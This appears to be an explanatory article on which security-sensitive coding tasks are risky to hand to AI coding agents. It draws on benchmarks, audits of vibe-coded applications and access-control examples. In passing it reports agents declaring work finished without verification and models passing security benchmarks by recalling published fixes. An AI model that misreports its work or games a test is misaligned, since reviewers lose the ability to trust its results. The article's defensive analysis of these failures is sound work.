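# Which security-sensitive coding tasks are too risky to delegate to AI agents, and why

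## What is a coding agent, and what makes a code change security-sensitive?

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit the files of a software project and run commands to complete a programming task. Older coding assistants offered to finish the line a programmer was typing. An agent takes on a whole task, such as a bug report, and returns a code change that somebody could put into use the same day. Delegating means giving an agent such a task to finish by itself, with a person seeing at most the result. Mistakes in much routine work do little harm. A misaligned button, for example, annoys people until someone fixes it. Other changes affect who can get into a program and what they can do there, and a mistake in those can go unnoticed because the program still appears to work.

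### From ticket to merged change

An imaginary web shop sells bicycle parts. Customers sign in, place orders and look up old ones, and the staff issue refunds. The owner opens a ticket, a written request in the project's task list, to let customers download the invoice for an order. The shop keeps its code on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and the owner assigns the ticket to GitHub's own coding agent.

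According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent works in its own temporary environment, where it can explore the code, make changes and run automated tests. It puts its edits on a branch, a parallel copy of the code that leaves the main version untouched. It then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge those edits into the main version. Someone normally reviews a pull request before it is merged. A session lasts at most 59 minutes, and each task produces one pull request. A team can set the agent to run on a schedule or whenever a new ticket appears, so nobody needs to be present to start it.

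The owner can ask for a plan before the agent writes any code, read the edits on the branch, and send the pull request back with comments. GitHub also prevents the agent from writing directly to the main branch, and requires a person with write access to approve before the project's automated workflows run on the agent's pull request. It checks the new code with a static scanner, which looks for known flaw patterns without running the code, and searches for passwords and keys left in the text and for outside packages with known flaws. GitHub still tells users to review and test everything before merging, because code can be syntactically correct but insecure.

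Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone follows that advice. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reconstructed the history of 29,585 pull requests, nearly all from the middle of 2025, from creation through review and revision to merge or closure. People carried out nearly all the merges. Automated accounts carried out only 54 (0.24%), and a person had reviewed the change beforehand in 33 of those. The logs show who merged each change and whether a review took place, but not how carefully the reviewer read the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests, though someone may have read the code without leaving a comment.

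An agent's claim that it has finished is even weaker evidence. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) studied 45 real working sessions with coding agents and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent verification after the last edit. The sample is small and the 95% interval is wide (17.1% to 35.7%), but the finding means that agents sometimes say they are done when no person or tool has independently checked the final code.

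### Degrees of delegation

Between typing every line oneself and never looking at the code there is a range, which four degrees cover well enough.

| Degree | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Proposes lines of code or an approach | Decides on every change and applies it |
| Supervised edit | Edits files and runs commands during a working session | Approves steps, or reads the edits as they arrive |
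| Unattended pull request | Completes the task and opens a pull request | Reads the result and merges it, or merges it unread |
| Automatic merge | Completes the task and merges once the automated checks pass | Steps in only if something fails |

Other authors divide the range differently. Khan and K S propose levels for coding agents, from a person applying every change to an agent that merges and deploys by itself within a set policy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents of all kinds by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent may still have to consult its user before each action, and a weak one may run alone on a simple, well-defined job. On this view, a task moves down the table only when someone decides to move it,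 even if the model improves.

A single product can span most of the range. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several permission modes. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode lets it edit files without asking, and the developer reviews the changes afterwards. In plan mode, it proposes changes without making them, and a bypass mode removes nearly all permission prompts. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions instead of the developer. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, but warns that it "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

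That warning matters because the classifier checks the agent's conduct while it works, not the security of the code it writes. It blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to follow hostile text that the agent has read. It would not stop an agent from writing an invoice page that shows customers each other's home addresses, because the agent would be editing the files it was supposed to edit.

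Automatic merge has also become an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop*, from February 2026, introduced an auto-fix setting, which has the agent try to repair whatever automated checks fail, and an auto-merge setting, which has it try to merge the pull request once all checks pass. Chung and Hassan point out that a project's rules can still require a person's approval first. Without such a rule, the checks are the only review, and the project's safety depends on what they cover.

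In vibe coding, people build software by instructing an agent in plain language and read little or none of the code. Even if they sit at the keyboard for the whole session and nominally supervise every edit, the work is unattended for security purposes.

### Flaws, ways in and permissions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability* in its glossary of security terms. One is a flaw or weakness "which could be exploited to violate the system security policy". In other words, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner meant to forbid.

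This makes the flaw depend on what the owner intended. Suppose any signed-in customer of the bicycle shop can open any invoice by its number. That is a vulnerability, because invoices contain names and addresses that the owner meant to keep private. The same code would be correct in the software of a public body that has to publish its invoices. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from the code alone. They also need to know who is supposed to see the invoices, and the owner may never have written that down.

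Security specialists classify software flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalogue hosted by the US non-profit organisation MITRE. MITRE's *About CWE* describes a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. Each CWE number refers to a kind of mistake, such as a missing permission check, while a vulnerability is an instance of that mistake in a particular program that somebody can exploit.

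NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Each such point is an entry point, and an attacker needs one to take advantage of a weakness. The bicycle shop already has a sign-in form, a search box and a form for uploading photographs with product reviews. The invoice feature adds a web address that takes an order number and sends back a document, which is another entry point. Researchers have also tried to measure attack surface, but for a single pull request, noticing that the change adds an entry point is already useful.

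An extension point is a place where a program accepts code, commands, templates or addresses from others and then runs them or acts on them. The shop has one if it lets outside developers install plug-ins, and another if it lets its accountant enter a web address to which it sends a notice of every new order (a webhook). An ordinary form carries less risk because the shop mostly just stores or displays what people enter.

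When a request arrives, the shop needs both authentication and access control. Authentication is checking who is making the request. Under NIST's definition, that can be a person, a program or a device, and the check often has to succeed before a system grants access. Access control, for which NIST's *access control* entry gives "authorization" as a synonym, is the set of rules and checks that determine what a user may do, including a user who has not signed in. When a customer named Ana signs in, the shop learns that her requests come from Ana. Whether she may see invoice 1042 depends on who placed order 1042, which is in the shop's records, and on the rule that customers see their own invoices and staff see everyone's. An agent could write an invoice page that requires a sign-in but never checks whether the order belongs to the customer, so the page would look protected while any signed-in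 customer could open every invoice.

### Why working code can still be insecure

Suppose the agent's pull request includes a test that signs in as a customer, requests the invoice for one of that customer's orders, and confirms that the right document arrives. This is a functional test, an automated check that the code does what was asked. A security test is an automated check that the code resists a particular kind of misuse. A security test for the invoice page would sign in as one customer, request another customer's invoice, and pass only if the shop refuses the request.

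Passing functional tests implies little about passing security tests, and vice versa. A page that shows every invoice to every visitor will pass any number of functional tests if they try only permitted requests. A page that refuses everyone is useless, yet it passes every security test that checks for refusals. Adding more tests of one kind never makes up for having none of the other, so the measure to look for in studies of agent-written code is the correct-and-secure rate, the share of solutions that pass both the functional and the security tests.

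Security tests are also harder to write than functional tests. The ticket states what a user should be able to do, and the functional test follows from it almost word for word. The ticket doesn't mention the visitor who has not signed in, the other customer, or the former employee whose staff account is still open, so someone has to think of each case and know the shop's rule for it. A set of security tests covers only the misuses its writers thought of, and code that passes all of them may still allow others.

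Ordinary use also fails to reveal when the invoice page shows too much, because customers still get their invoices and have nothing to complain about. If invoices failed to download, they would complain the same day. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* that errors in security-relevant changes may get past test suites and static scanners and weaken a system without any failure that people would notice at once.

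### Judging a change by its effect

A change is security-sensitive if it alters who can reach the code, what they may do there, or what protects data. The invoice ticket qualifies, even though the word "security" never appears in it. The change creates an address that anyone on the internet can call, and it requires a decision about which customers may see which documents.

File names and the size of a change are poor substitutes for this test. Changing one word in a settings file can make the shop's folder of invoices public, while a redesign of sixty page templates may change only colours. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment inside the sign-in code is harmless. Bug reports can also be misleading. "Customers get logged out while they compare parts" sounds like a complaint about convenience, but the obvious fix keeps people signed in for longer, including anyone who has walked away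 from a shared computer.

Published definitions rely more on what a change is explicitly about. Siddiq and colleagues count a pull request as security-related if its stated intent or its code explicitly involves areas such as authentication or authorization logic, cryptography, secure configuration or security updates to outside packages. They searched titles and descriptions for keywords, checked the matches by hand, and confirmed 1,293 such pull requests among more than 33,000, or about 4%. This approach suits a study of how agents carry out security work, but it is much less useful for estimating how many agent changes affect security. A keyword search could easily miss a pull request called "Add invoice download", and the 4% includes documentation changes, which don't affect anyone's access.

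GitHub sorts tasks by subject too. It suggests that newcomers to its agent start with bug fixes, user interface changes, tests and documentation, and that people may prefer to keep for themselves "Tasks involving security, personally identifiable information, authentication repercussions" and tasks with substantial business logic or ambiguous requirements. This is sensible advice, but the invoice ticket belongs on both lists because it is a small addition to the user interface that handles personal information. GitHub also doesn't rule out all security work for agents. Its guidance on responsible use includes security-related fixes among the jobs a team can delegate.

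So the shop's owner must decide how much to leave to an agent, as well as whether to use one. She could write the access rule and its security test herself and let the agent lay out the invoice. She could let the agent do everything, then read the change line by line before merging. She could also turn on automatic merge and trust the checks, which would be reasonable for a new colour scheme. For each kind of change, a team has to judge how far it can move from suggestion towards automatic merge before the likely harm from an unnoticed flaw outweighs the time saved.

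## How often do agents write insecure code on such tasks, and do people do better?

The newest coding agents write working code for most of the security-sensitive tasks researchers give them, but most of that working code is insecure. It is harder to tell whether people would do better, because researchers based many of the tasks on mistakes people had made.

### How SusVibes builds a task

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 programming tasks for coding agents. In each task, the agent must build a feature that, in a real open-source project, once had a vulnerability and was later fixed. One task involves the function that checks a typed password against the stored one in Django, a Python toolkit for building websites.

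The researchers started with more than 20,000 commits (saved changes to a project's code) that had fixed known vulnerabilities over the previous ten years. They kept the fixes to projects written in recent versions of Python that also changed the project's tests, since only a new test could detect the flaw. Then they split each fix into repaired code and new tests. The new tests became candidate security tests, and the project's existing tests became the functional tests.

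Next they took the version just before the fix, in which the feature worked but contained the flaw, and had an agent delete the feature. In the Django task, the agent deleted the password check. They used the flawed version so that no trace of the repair could help the agent under test. A second agent read the deleted code and wrote a request for the feature. The request describes what the feature should do, but not how to implement it or make it secure, much as the owner of the bicycle shop would ask for invoice downloads without mentioning other customers' invoices.

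This procedure could have produced unfair tasks if a repair depended on code that the request gave no reason to write. To prevent this, a third agent tried to match every line of the repaired feature to a requirement in the request. If a line had no match, the procedure deleted a larger piece of code and wrote a new request.

The researchers then ran the tests on three versions of each project, and kept a task only if the results came out as follows.

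| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Original feature, with the flaw | Pass | Fail |
| Repaired feature | Pass | Pass |

The flawed original code has to pass the functional tests, so those tests can't detect the flaw in any task in the set. People also checked each security test by hand. A test that developers wrote for their own fix may reject a different fix that is just as safe, so the researchers rewrote tests that depended on details of the original code.

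The finished tasks resemble real work in size. The average project has 236,000 lines of code, and the average reference solution has 175 lines in about two files. The tasks come from 100 projects and cover 79 CWE categories. On average, 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests check each solution.

### What the first twelve agents scored

Zhao and colleagues tested three agent programs (SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code) with four language models each, and counted one attempt per task. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often, on 57.0% of the tasks (about 106). Its code was both correct and secure on 11.8% (22 tasks). On 45.2% of the tasks, its code worked but contained the flaw, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure (45.2/57.0).

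The relevant percentage depends on how a team delegates. On tasks like these, a project owner would get what she needed 11.8% of the time. If she merges whatever passes the functional tests, the 79.3% is more relevant. The tests remove the solutions that don't work, but almost four in five of the changes she merges would still contain the flaw.

The best correct-and-secure rate was slightly higher, at 12.9%, for SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, but a lead of two tasks is too small to mean much. The rate averaged 8.4% across all twelve combinations.

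Zhao and colleagues' results give no sign that models better at writing working code also write more secure code. On the tasks that all four models solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest at writing working code, wrote secure code most often (30.4%), and Claude 4 Sonnet, the strongest, did so least often (18.3%). The exact ranking is uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved more than 37 of the 186 tasks with any agent program, so these comparisons rest on a few dozen tasks at most.

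In the Django task, the agent's code was functionally correct but insecure. Its password check always gave the correct result, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password, whereas the repaired version does the same amount of work in every case. An outsider could have timed the responses to learn which usernames existed. The functional test missed this because it checks results and ignores response times.

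The feature requests contained no security guidance, but the agents did have a brief general reminder to consider security, and more specific hints raised the correct-and-secure rate by only about three points. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) argues that part of the gap on benchmarks of this kind exists because nobody gave the model the security requirements. That is a fair defence of the models, but it doesn't help a team whose tickets omit those requirements, as the SusVibes requests did and most tickets do.

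Modal supplied computing, Google gave credits for its Gemini models, and HydroX AI, which employs one of the authors, paid for part of the work. None of the three had an obvious interest in a low score.

### What changed with newer models

Endor Labs, which sells a security product for coding agents, runs a public leaderboard on SusVibes. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) covers 21 combinations of agent and model, with entries up to the end of May 2026. The leaderboard uses an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes, so its scores shouldn't be compared with the 11.8% above. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 11.8% on the 186 tasks, scores 7.8% here. Comparisons within the leaderboard are safer. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

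| Agent and model | Working code | Correct and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
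| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |

From Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4.6, agents finished far more of the tasks, but the secure share of their working code stayed at 13% or 14%. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe*, which introduced the leaderboard, concluded that agents were "not getting better at writing safe code", but later entries have improved. With GPT-5.5, about three in ten working solutions were secure. Hyrax (2026), another vendor, reports a similar proportion from Endor's run of Claude Fable 5 on 10 June, in which 59.8% of solutions worked and 19.0% were both correct and secure.

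That progress doesn't necessarily make careless delegation safer. Researchers often track the functionality-security gap, which *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) defines as the difference between how often generated code appears to work and how often it is also secure. The gap is 47.5 percentage points for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.9 for Cursor with GPT-5.5. A team that merged everything that passed the functional tests would therefore take in more insecure changes from the newer agent. A larger share of its working code is secure, but so much more of its code works that the number of insecure changes still rises.

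The scores may also overstate how securely agents write code, because the fixes behind the tasks are public and a model may have seen them in training. In an audit, Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning* found that recalling the published fix was the most common form of confirmed cheating. Endor has since added safeguards, but any recall they miss still raises the secure score. An agent building a feature that nobody has built before would have no published fix to recall.

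A second study, by Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report, reached a similar result in July 2026. It tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SusVibes and on CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short pieces of code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that these models solved 83–95% of the tasks correctly, compared with 44–61% for an earlier generation. Only 24–36% of the answers were both correct and free of the flaw that the task was designed to expose.

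*Capability Without Security*, a summary by Checkmarx, which commissioned the study, instead gives the second range as a share of the working code, which would make the correct-and-secure rate about 20% to 34%. Under either wording, more than half of the working code was insecure.

Kabanov also found that the model that wrote correct code most often in one of the tests ranked last for security. In several cases he audited, a model's planning notes included the right defence but its code did not. Even his most elaborate procedure, with a written threat model before coding and a separate security review afterward, brought the share of code that was both correct and secure to 56% at best.

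Checkmarx sells application security testing, so it gains from findings like these. Checkmarx says The Weather Report kept control of the design, analysis and conclusions. A sponsor can still choose which question to ask, and "how often is AI code insecure?" suits a company that sells scanners. The finding still deserves some trust because SusVibes, whose authors don't sell scanners, had found the same gap with older models.

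Veracode, which also sells scanners, tests language models on small programming tasks in Java, Python, C# and JavaScript, rather than testing agents in large projects. The prompts don't mention security, and Veracode scans the answers for four kinds of flaw. The average pass rate barely changed for more than a year. It was about 55% in the *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (Veracode, 2026) and 56% in the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (Veracode, 2026), published in the summer. In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain, to an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73%.

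The gain is smaller than the announcement suggests. It compares the 73% with a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini the previous November, so the best score rose by only one point in almost a year. The average is doubtful too. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, notes that Veracode tested 11 models in the summer and 18 in the autumn, so part of the rise may come from the addition of stronger models. He also found that the pass rates for the four kinds of flaw average only 50.4%, compared with the 62% in the headline, and that Veracode doesn't explain the difference.

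Pass rates varied widely by type of flaw, so the breakdown is more useful than the average. Models passed 87.4% of the checks for weak cryptography and 83.7% for SQL injection, in which a visitor's input becomes part of a database command. They passed only 18% for cross-site scripting, in which untrusted text runs as code in someone's browser, and 12.6% for log injection, in which unfiltered input is written to a program's log files. The cross-site scripting figure had risen by three percentage points since the summer, and the other three had hardly changed.

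Vonk suggests this is because a model can prevent cross-site scripting by picking a standard safe function, but has to follow the data through the whole program to prevent log injection. If he is right, the invoice page is also a hard case, since the agent would have to find out from elsewhere in the shop's code how orders relate to customers. Veracode's four categories don't include missing permission checks, so its scores can't confirm this.

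Veracode's (2026) security figures also don't measure whether the code works. The report pairs them with a syntax figure of nearly 100%, but that only means the code compiles. Code can compile and avoid the flaw without doing its job. Veracode's 73% is therefore compatible with SusVibes's 24%, and it is weak evidence of how well an agent would add a feature to 200,000 lines of someone else's code.

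### Why these rates don't describe ordinary work

Endor Labs also concluded from the benchmark that more than 80% of AI-generated code introduces vulnerabilities "in realistic settings". The SusVibes results don't support a claim that broad. The projects are real and the requests are realistic, but the selection of tasks is extremely unusual. Zhao and colleagues included a feature only if a developer had built it insecurely and the project had later repaired it and written a test. They left out every feature that developers got right the first time, as well as routine work such as changing colour schemes and correcting spelling, which takes up much of developers' time.

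The same selection prevents any comparison with people. The developers who first wrote these features all produced code that passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so their correct-and-secure rate is zero by construction. An agent's rate of 11.8% is higher, but this doesn't show that agents write secure code more often than people do.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers build 1,000 features and 50 of them are insecure, a rate of 5%. A benchmark consists of only those 50, and an agent writes insecure code for 40 of them, so its reported failure rate is 80%. If the agent made no mistakes on the other 950 features, its overall rate would be 4%, slightly better than the developers'. If it got one in ten of the others wrong, its overall rate would be 13.5%, far worse. It would match the developers if it got 10 of the 950 wrong. Because the benchmark includes none of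 those 950 features, its results can't be used to tell whether the agent is better or worse than the developers overall.

Some features of the benchmark make agents look safer than they are. The security tests check for little beyond the historical flaw, so a solution that avoids it but introduces a different one can still count as secure. Other features may make agents look less safe than they are. No one reviews the code and returns it with comments, and no one can answer questions about who should have access to what.

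Even so, the rates are useful for assessing changes like the invoice download, which involve a security decision that neither the ticket nor the functional tests cover. They can't be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities to expect from the rest of a project's tickets, because the benchmark consists of past failures.

### Comparing agents with people

Few studies have compared people and AI on the same coding tasks. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that security benchmarks typically analyse AI-generated code without a matching human version, and that studies of real repositories don't compare each piece of AI code with a human implementation of the same function. *Decalage* (2026) summarises two older experiments on people who used coding assistants. In one, participants with an assistant wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it. In the other,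 58 students writing in C had at most 10% more critical bugs with an assistant than without. Participants in both experiments decided what to do with each suggestion, so the results provide little evidence about agents that do the whole job alone.

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the comparison with people fairer by putting agents in the situations in which developers actually introduced vulnerabilities. They argue that earlier benchmarks don't do this. For each of the 105 tasks, they identified the point in a project's history at which the flaw entered the code, and started the agent there. The tasks come from 41 projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for finding bugs in open-source software. They are written in C and C++, where memory errors are a common source of vulnerabilities, and require the agent to edit several files in a large project. Functional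 tests check whether the code works, and the security check combines static analysis with running the program.

In a test of five agents with five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best combination solved 25 of 105 tasks (23.8%) correctly and securely. This is about double the best result on the 186 SusVibes tasks, but the two sets of tasks differ in languages, kinds of flaw and detection methods, so the higher rate isn't a sign of progress.

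In SecureVibeBench, the agent starts from roughly the same code as the developer did, which removes one objection to comparing agents with people. The larger objection is that every task is still one that a developer got wrong, so the human score is again zero by construction. The best agent did the job and avoided the developer's mistake about a quarter of the time. To find out who is safer, researchers would also need to count how often agents introduce flaws in a sample of comparable changes that developers got right.

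Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar counts publicly disclosed vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code. This count can show that agents' flaws reach released software, which no benchmark can do. It can't give a rate of flaws, because nobody knows how much AI-written code they came from. The total could rise because agents wrote more code, even if each line became safer. The count also misses flaws in AI-written code if the software's history doesn't show that AI wrote it, and there is no matching count for people doing similar work.

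*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing agents and people in ordinary work. It covers almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had all chosen to install Entire, a tool that records sessions and marks which lines of each commit came from the agent, so the researchers could sort the work by author. In 41.1% of sessions, the agent wrote practically all the committed code, which the paper calls vibe coding. In 33.9%, the agent and the person both contributed, and in 25.0% the person wrote everything and used the agent for jobs such as explaining code.

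Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a static scanner, on each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings in the files the commit changed. Human-only commits introduced 0.12 findings per 1,000 added lines and vibe-coded commits 0.47, a ratio they put at about 3.8. At the vibe-coded rate, a change of 175 lines, the size of an average SusVibes solution, would introduce 0.08 findings on average. Routine work evidently produces far fewer detectable flaws than a benchmark of known failures, even allowing for what a scanner misses.

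The figure of 3.8 compares code by different authors who weren't doing the same tasks. Someone who lets an agent write everything may be starting a new web application, while someone who types every line may be adjusting a mature library. Baumann and colleagues adjusted their cost comparison for the purpose of the prompts and the type of project, but they report the security findings as unadjusted rates per line. The type of work could therefore account for some of the difference, though how much is unknown.

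The detection method also limits what the result shows. Two of Semgrep's rules produced 46% of findings, and one rule about build settings produced a third of the total. That rule flags projects that refer to an outside automation step by a label that the step's owner can later point at different code. This is a real weakness, but much less serious than a flaw that lets a stranger read invoices. If agents simply create more build files than people do, this rule alone would raise their rate. A scanner is also likely to overlook a missing ownership check, the mistake that matters most on the invoice page, because it leaves no suspicious pattern in the code. The true difference in access-control flaws could be larger or smaller than 3.8.

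The line counts also make the rates hard to compare. The study's overall rate is 0.13 findings per 1,000 lines, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure pools all the commits, vibe-coded commits contributed at most about 6% of the added lines, although 41% of the sessions were vibe-coded. In that case, some human-only commits must have been very large. People do write large changes, but they also add whole libraries, data files and machine-generated code in a single commit, which would lower the human rate even if they programmed no more carefully.

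Another limitation is that the developers are early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The funding gives no reason to suspect the result, since it came mainly from public research agencies and philanthropic foundations. Vibe-coded commits probably did introduce more scanner-detected flaws per line in these projects, but the size of the difference could change considerably if someone compared similar commits.

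The sessions in which both people and agents wrote code may be the most interesting for decisions about delegation. Commits from these sessions introduced 0.15 findings per 1,000 lines, close to the human-only 0.12 and less than a third of the vibe-coded rate. If agents' code were simply worse wherever it appeared, the mixed rate should have been further from the human-only rate. People who write part of a change may also read the rest and catch mistakes, they may keep the delicate parts for themselves, or careful developers may prefer to work this way. The data don't show which or how many of these explanations are right. The label "vibe coding" is also based only on who wrote the lines, so some of those users may have read every one of them.

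## Why are changes to login and access control hard to hand over?

Changes to login and access control are hard to delegate because an agent often has to enforce a rule that nobody has told it, and enforce it everywhere. If it misses one place, ordinary use won't reveal the gap. Studies of agent-built applications repeatedly find such gaps, although agents now handle the simplest cases fairly well.

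### Four checks on one invoice

When someone requests an invoice from the bicycle shop, up to four separate checks decide what happens.

| Check | Question for the shop | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Login check | Is this a signed-in user, and which one? | Strangers get in |
| Function check | May someone with this role use this feature at all? | Customers can issue refunds |
| Record check | May this person see this particular invoice? | Ana can open Ben's invoices |
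| Database rule | Will the database itself refuse to hand over this row? | Any gap in the other checks exposes the data |

When Ana asks for Ben's invoice, she passes the login and function checks, so only the record check can stop her. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, calls a failure of this check "broken object level authorization". According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*, OWASP ranked it first in its 2023 list of risks to APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. OWASP recommends a record check at every address that receives a record's identifier and acts on that record, so an agent that adds ten such addresses could forget the check at any of them.

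The login, function and record checks normally run in the program on the shop's server. Hiding the refund button from customers doesn't replace these checks, because someone can send the request without the button. The database can also enforce access rules itself, through row-level security. The owner attaches a rule to a table, such as "customers may read only rows that carry their own customer number", and the database applies it to every request for data. In a shop with a conventional server program, this is a second safeguard. In some applications, the visitor's browser sends requests directly to the database, and the rule may be the only safeguard.

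### The answer is in the owner's policy

An agent can learn from the shop's code that every order carries a customer number, and it can reasonably guess that customers are allowed to see their own invoices. But the code doesn't show whether the treasurer of a cycling club is allowed to see what the club's members ordered, or whether warehouse staff need customers' home addresses. Whichever answer the agent picks, its code will run without an error.

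An agent can build many good security controls and still get the underlying decision wrong, as a case from the security firm Sygnia shows. Sygnia tested software that a financial services firm had built, largely with Claude, to let people apply to become customers. Applicants could leave a half-finished form and return to it before they had an account, so the software had to recognise them without a password. According to The Next Web's *The AI wrote every security control. It skipped the question underneath*, Claude planned temporary access tokens (strings that a browser presents to show it may continue), expiry times, rate limits, audit logs and detection of suspicious activity.

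All of these are real protections, but Sygnia described them as "wrapped around the wrong trust decision" because the application gave a token to anyone who supplied an applicant's identifier. An identifier specifies a record but doesn't prove that the person supplying it has any right to that record. One applicant could therefore reach another's Social Security number and payment details, along with the records of any co-applicants.

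It was up to the firm to decide what proof to require from a returning applicant, such as a code sent to a phone number it had already verified, and to weigh the risk of exposure against the number of applicants who would give up. Sygnia advises clients to put the requirement in the prompt and to ask for tests that one applicant cannot get another's access. The case is better evidence of how such a flaw arises than of how often, because the client is anonymous and Sygnia announced the finding alongside a new AI security service.

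Even when a prompt states the access policy, an agent may not apply it in every case it covers. Tenzai, a security start-up, had five coding agents each build the same three web applications from identical prompts. The prompts specified the required functions exactly but gave no security advice. In a talk summary for AppSec Day Israel (2026), Tenzai reports that the agents handled basic permission rules reasonably well but struggled as the rules became more complex, "despite clear and detailed guidance in our prompts".

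### A check that anonymous visitors skip

One of Tenzai's examples shows how this happens within a few lines. Claude had written the code with which users of a shopping site delete products. Under the site's rule, administrators could delete any product and sellers only their own. 21CTO's *Do AI Coding Agents Introduce Critical Security Flaws?* reproduces the code, which works in this order:

1. The program looks at whether the request comes from a signed-in user.
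2. If it does, the program checks the user's role and who owns the product, and refuses a seller who is trying to delete someone else's.
3. The program deletes the product.

The deletion code is outside the section that applies to signed-in users, so when nobody has signed in, the program skips the role and ownership check and proceeds to delete.

| Who asks | What should happen | What the code does |
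|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Delete | Deletes |
| Seller, own product | Delete | Deletes |
| Seller, someone else's product | Refuse | Refuses |
| Visitor who has not signed in | Refuse | Deletes |

This policy is absurd because it gives a stranger more power than a seller, yet the code gives the right result in three cases out of four. Functional tests would cover the administrator and the seller with her own product. A tester who thought about misuse would probably add the seller who tries to delete a rival's product, because the rule includes that case, and that test would pass too. Reading the code may not help much either, because the comment above the check accurately describes it as applying if the user is authenticated.

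The usual remedy is to refuse by default. The program rejects anyone it can't identify, then anyone without the right role or ownership, and deletes only after both checks pass. If the programmer forgets a case, someone who should have access sees an error and reports it, whereas in Claude's version the forgotten case allowed the deletion to go through.

SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* quotes Tenzai as saying that improper authorization in APIs was among its most common findings. Claude's version at least contained a check that a reviewer could question. Often the check is missing entirely, so the changed lines shown in a pull request include no faulty check for a reviewer to notice.

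### What an audit of 200 live applications found

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for flaws in software that people had already put online. They searched GitHub for projects with traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds web applications from plain-language instructions. They found 74,800 projects and kept 38,078 after removing trivial, oversized and undocumented ones. They counted a project as vibe-coded if its first commit was AI-written and AI accounted for at least 90% of both its commits and its lines of code. That left 9,041 applications. Nearly all were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. The researchers drew 200 of these at random.

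Each of the 200 went through four AI audits, one for each pairing of two agents with two sets of security instructions. The audits produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates and kept only flaws that AI had introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then traced whether outside input could reach the suspect code and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently read the code and examined the site, and kept the 1,186 flaws that both judged exploitable.

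Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one flaw. Broken access control was the largest class, with 339 flaws (28.58% of the total) in 64% of the applications. Authentication failures, such as missing or ineffective identity checks, accounted for another 176 flaws and affected 51.5% of the applications. The paper rates 268 of the 339 access-control flaws (79%) as critical or high in severity, compared with 66% of all flaws. About 77% of the access-control flaws were in server code, where the function and record checks normally belong.

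The procedure probably missed few flaws. Two outside researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the results, and every flaw they found was already on the list. But the sample was small, so a miss rate of up to 15% would still be consistent with that outcome. The procedure also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, OWASP's deliberately insecure training application. Claude Code helped audit applications it had built, which could have biased the results, but a second agent and the human reviewers should limit any such bias.

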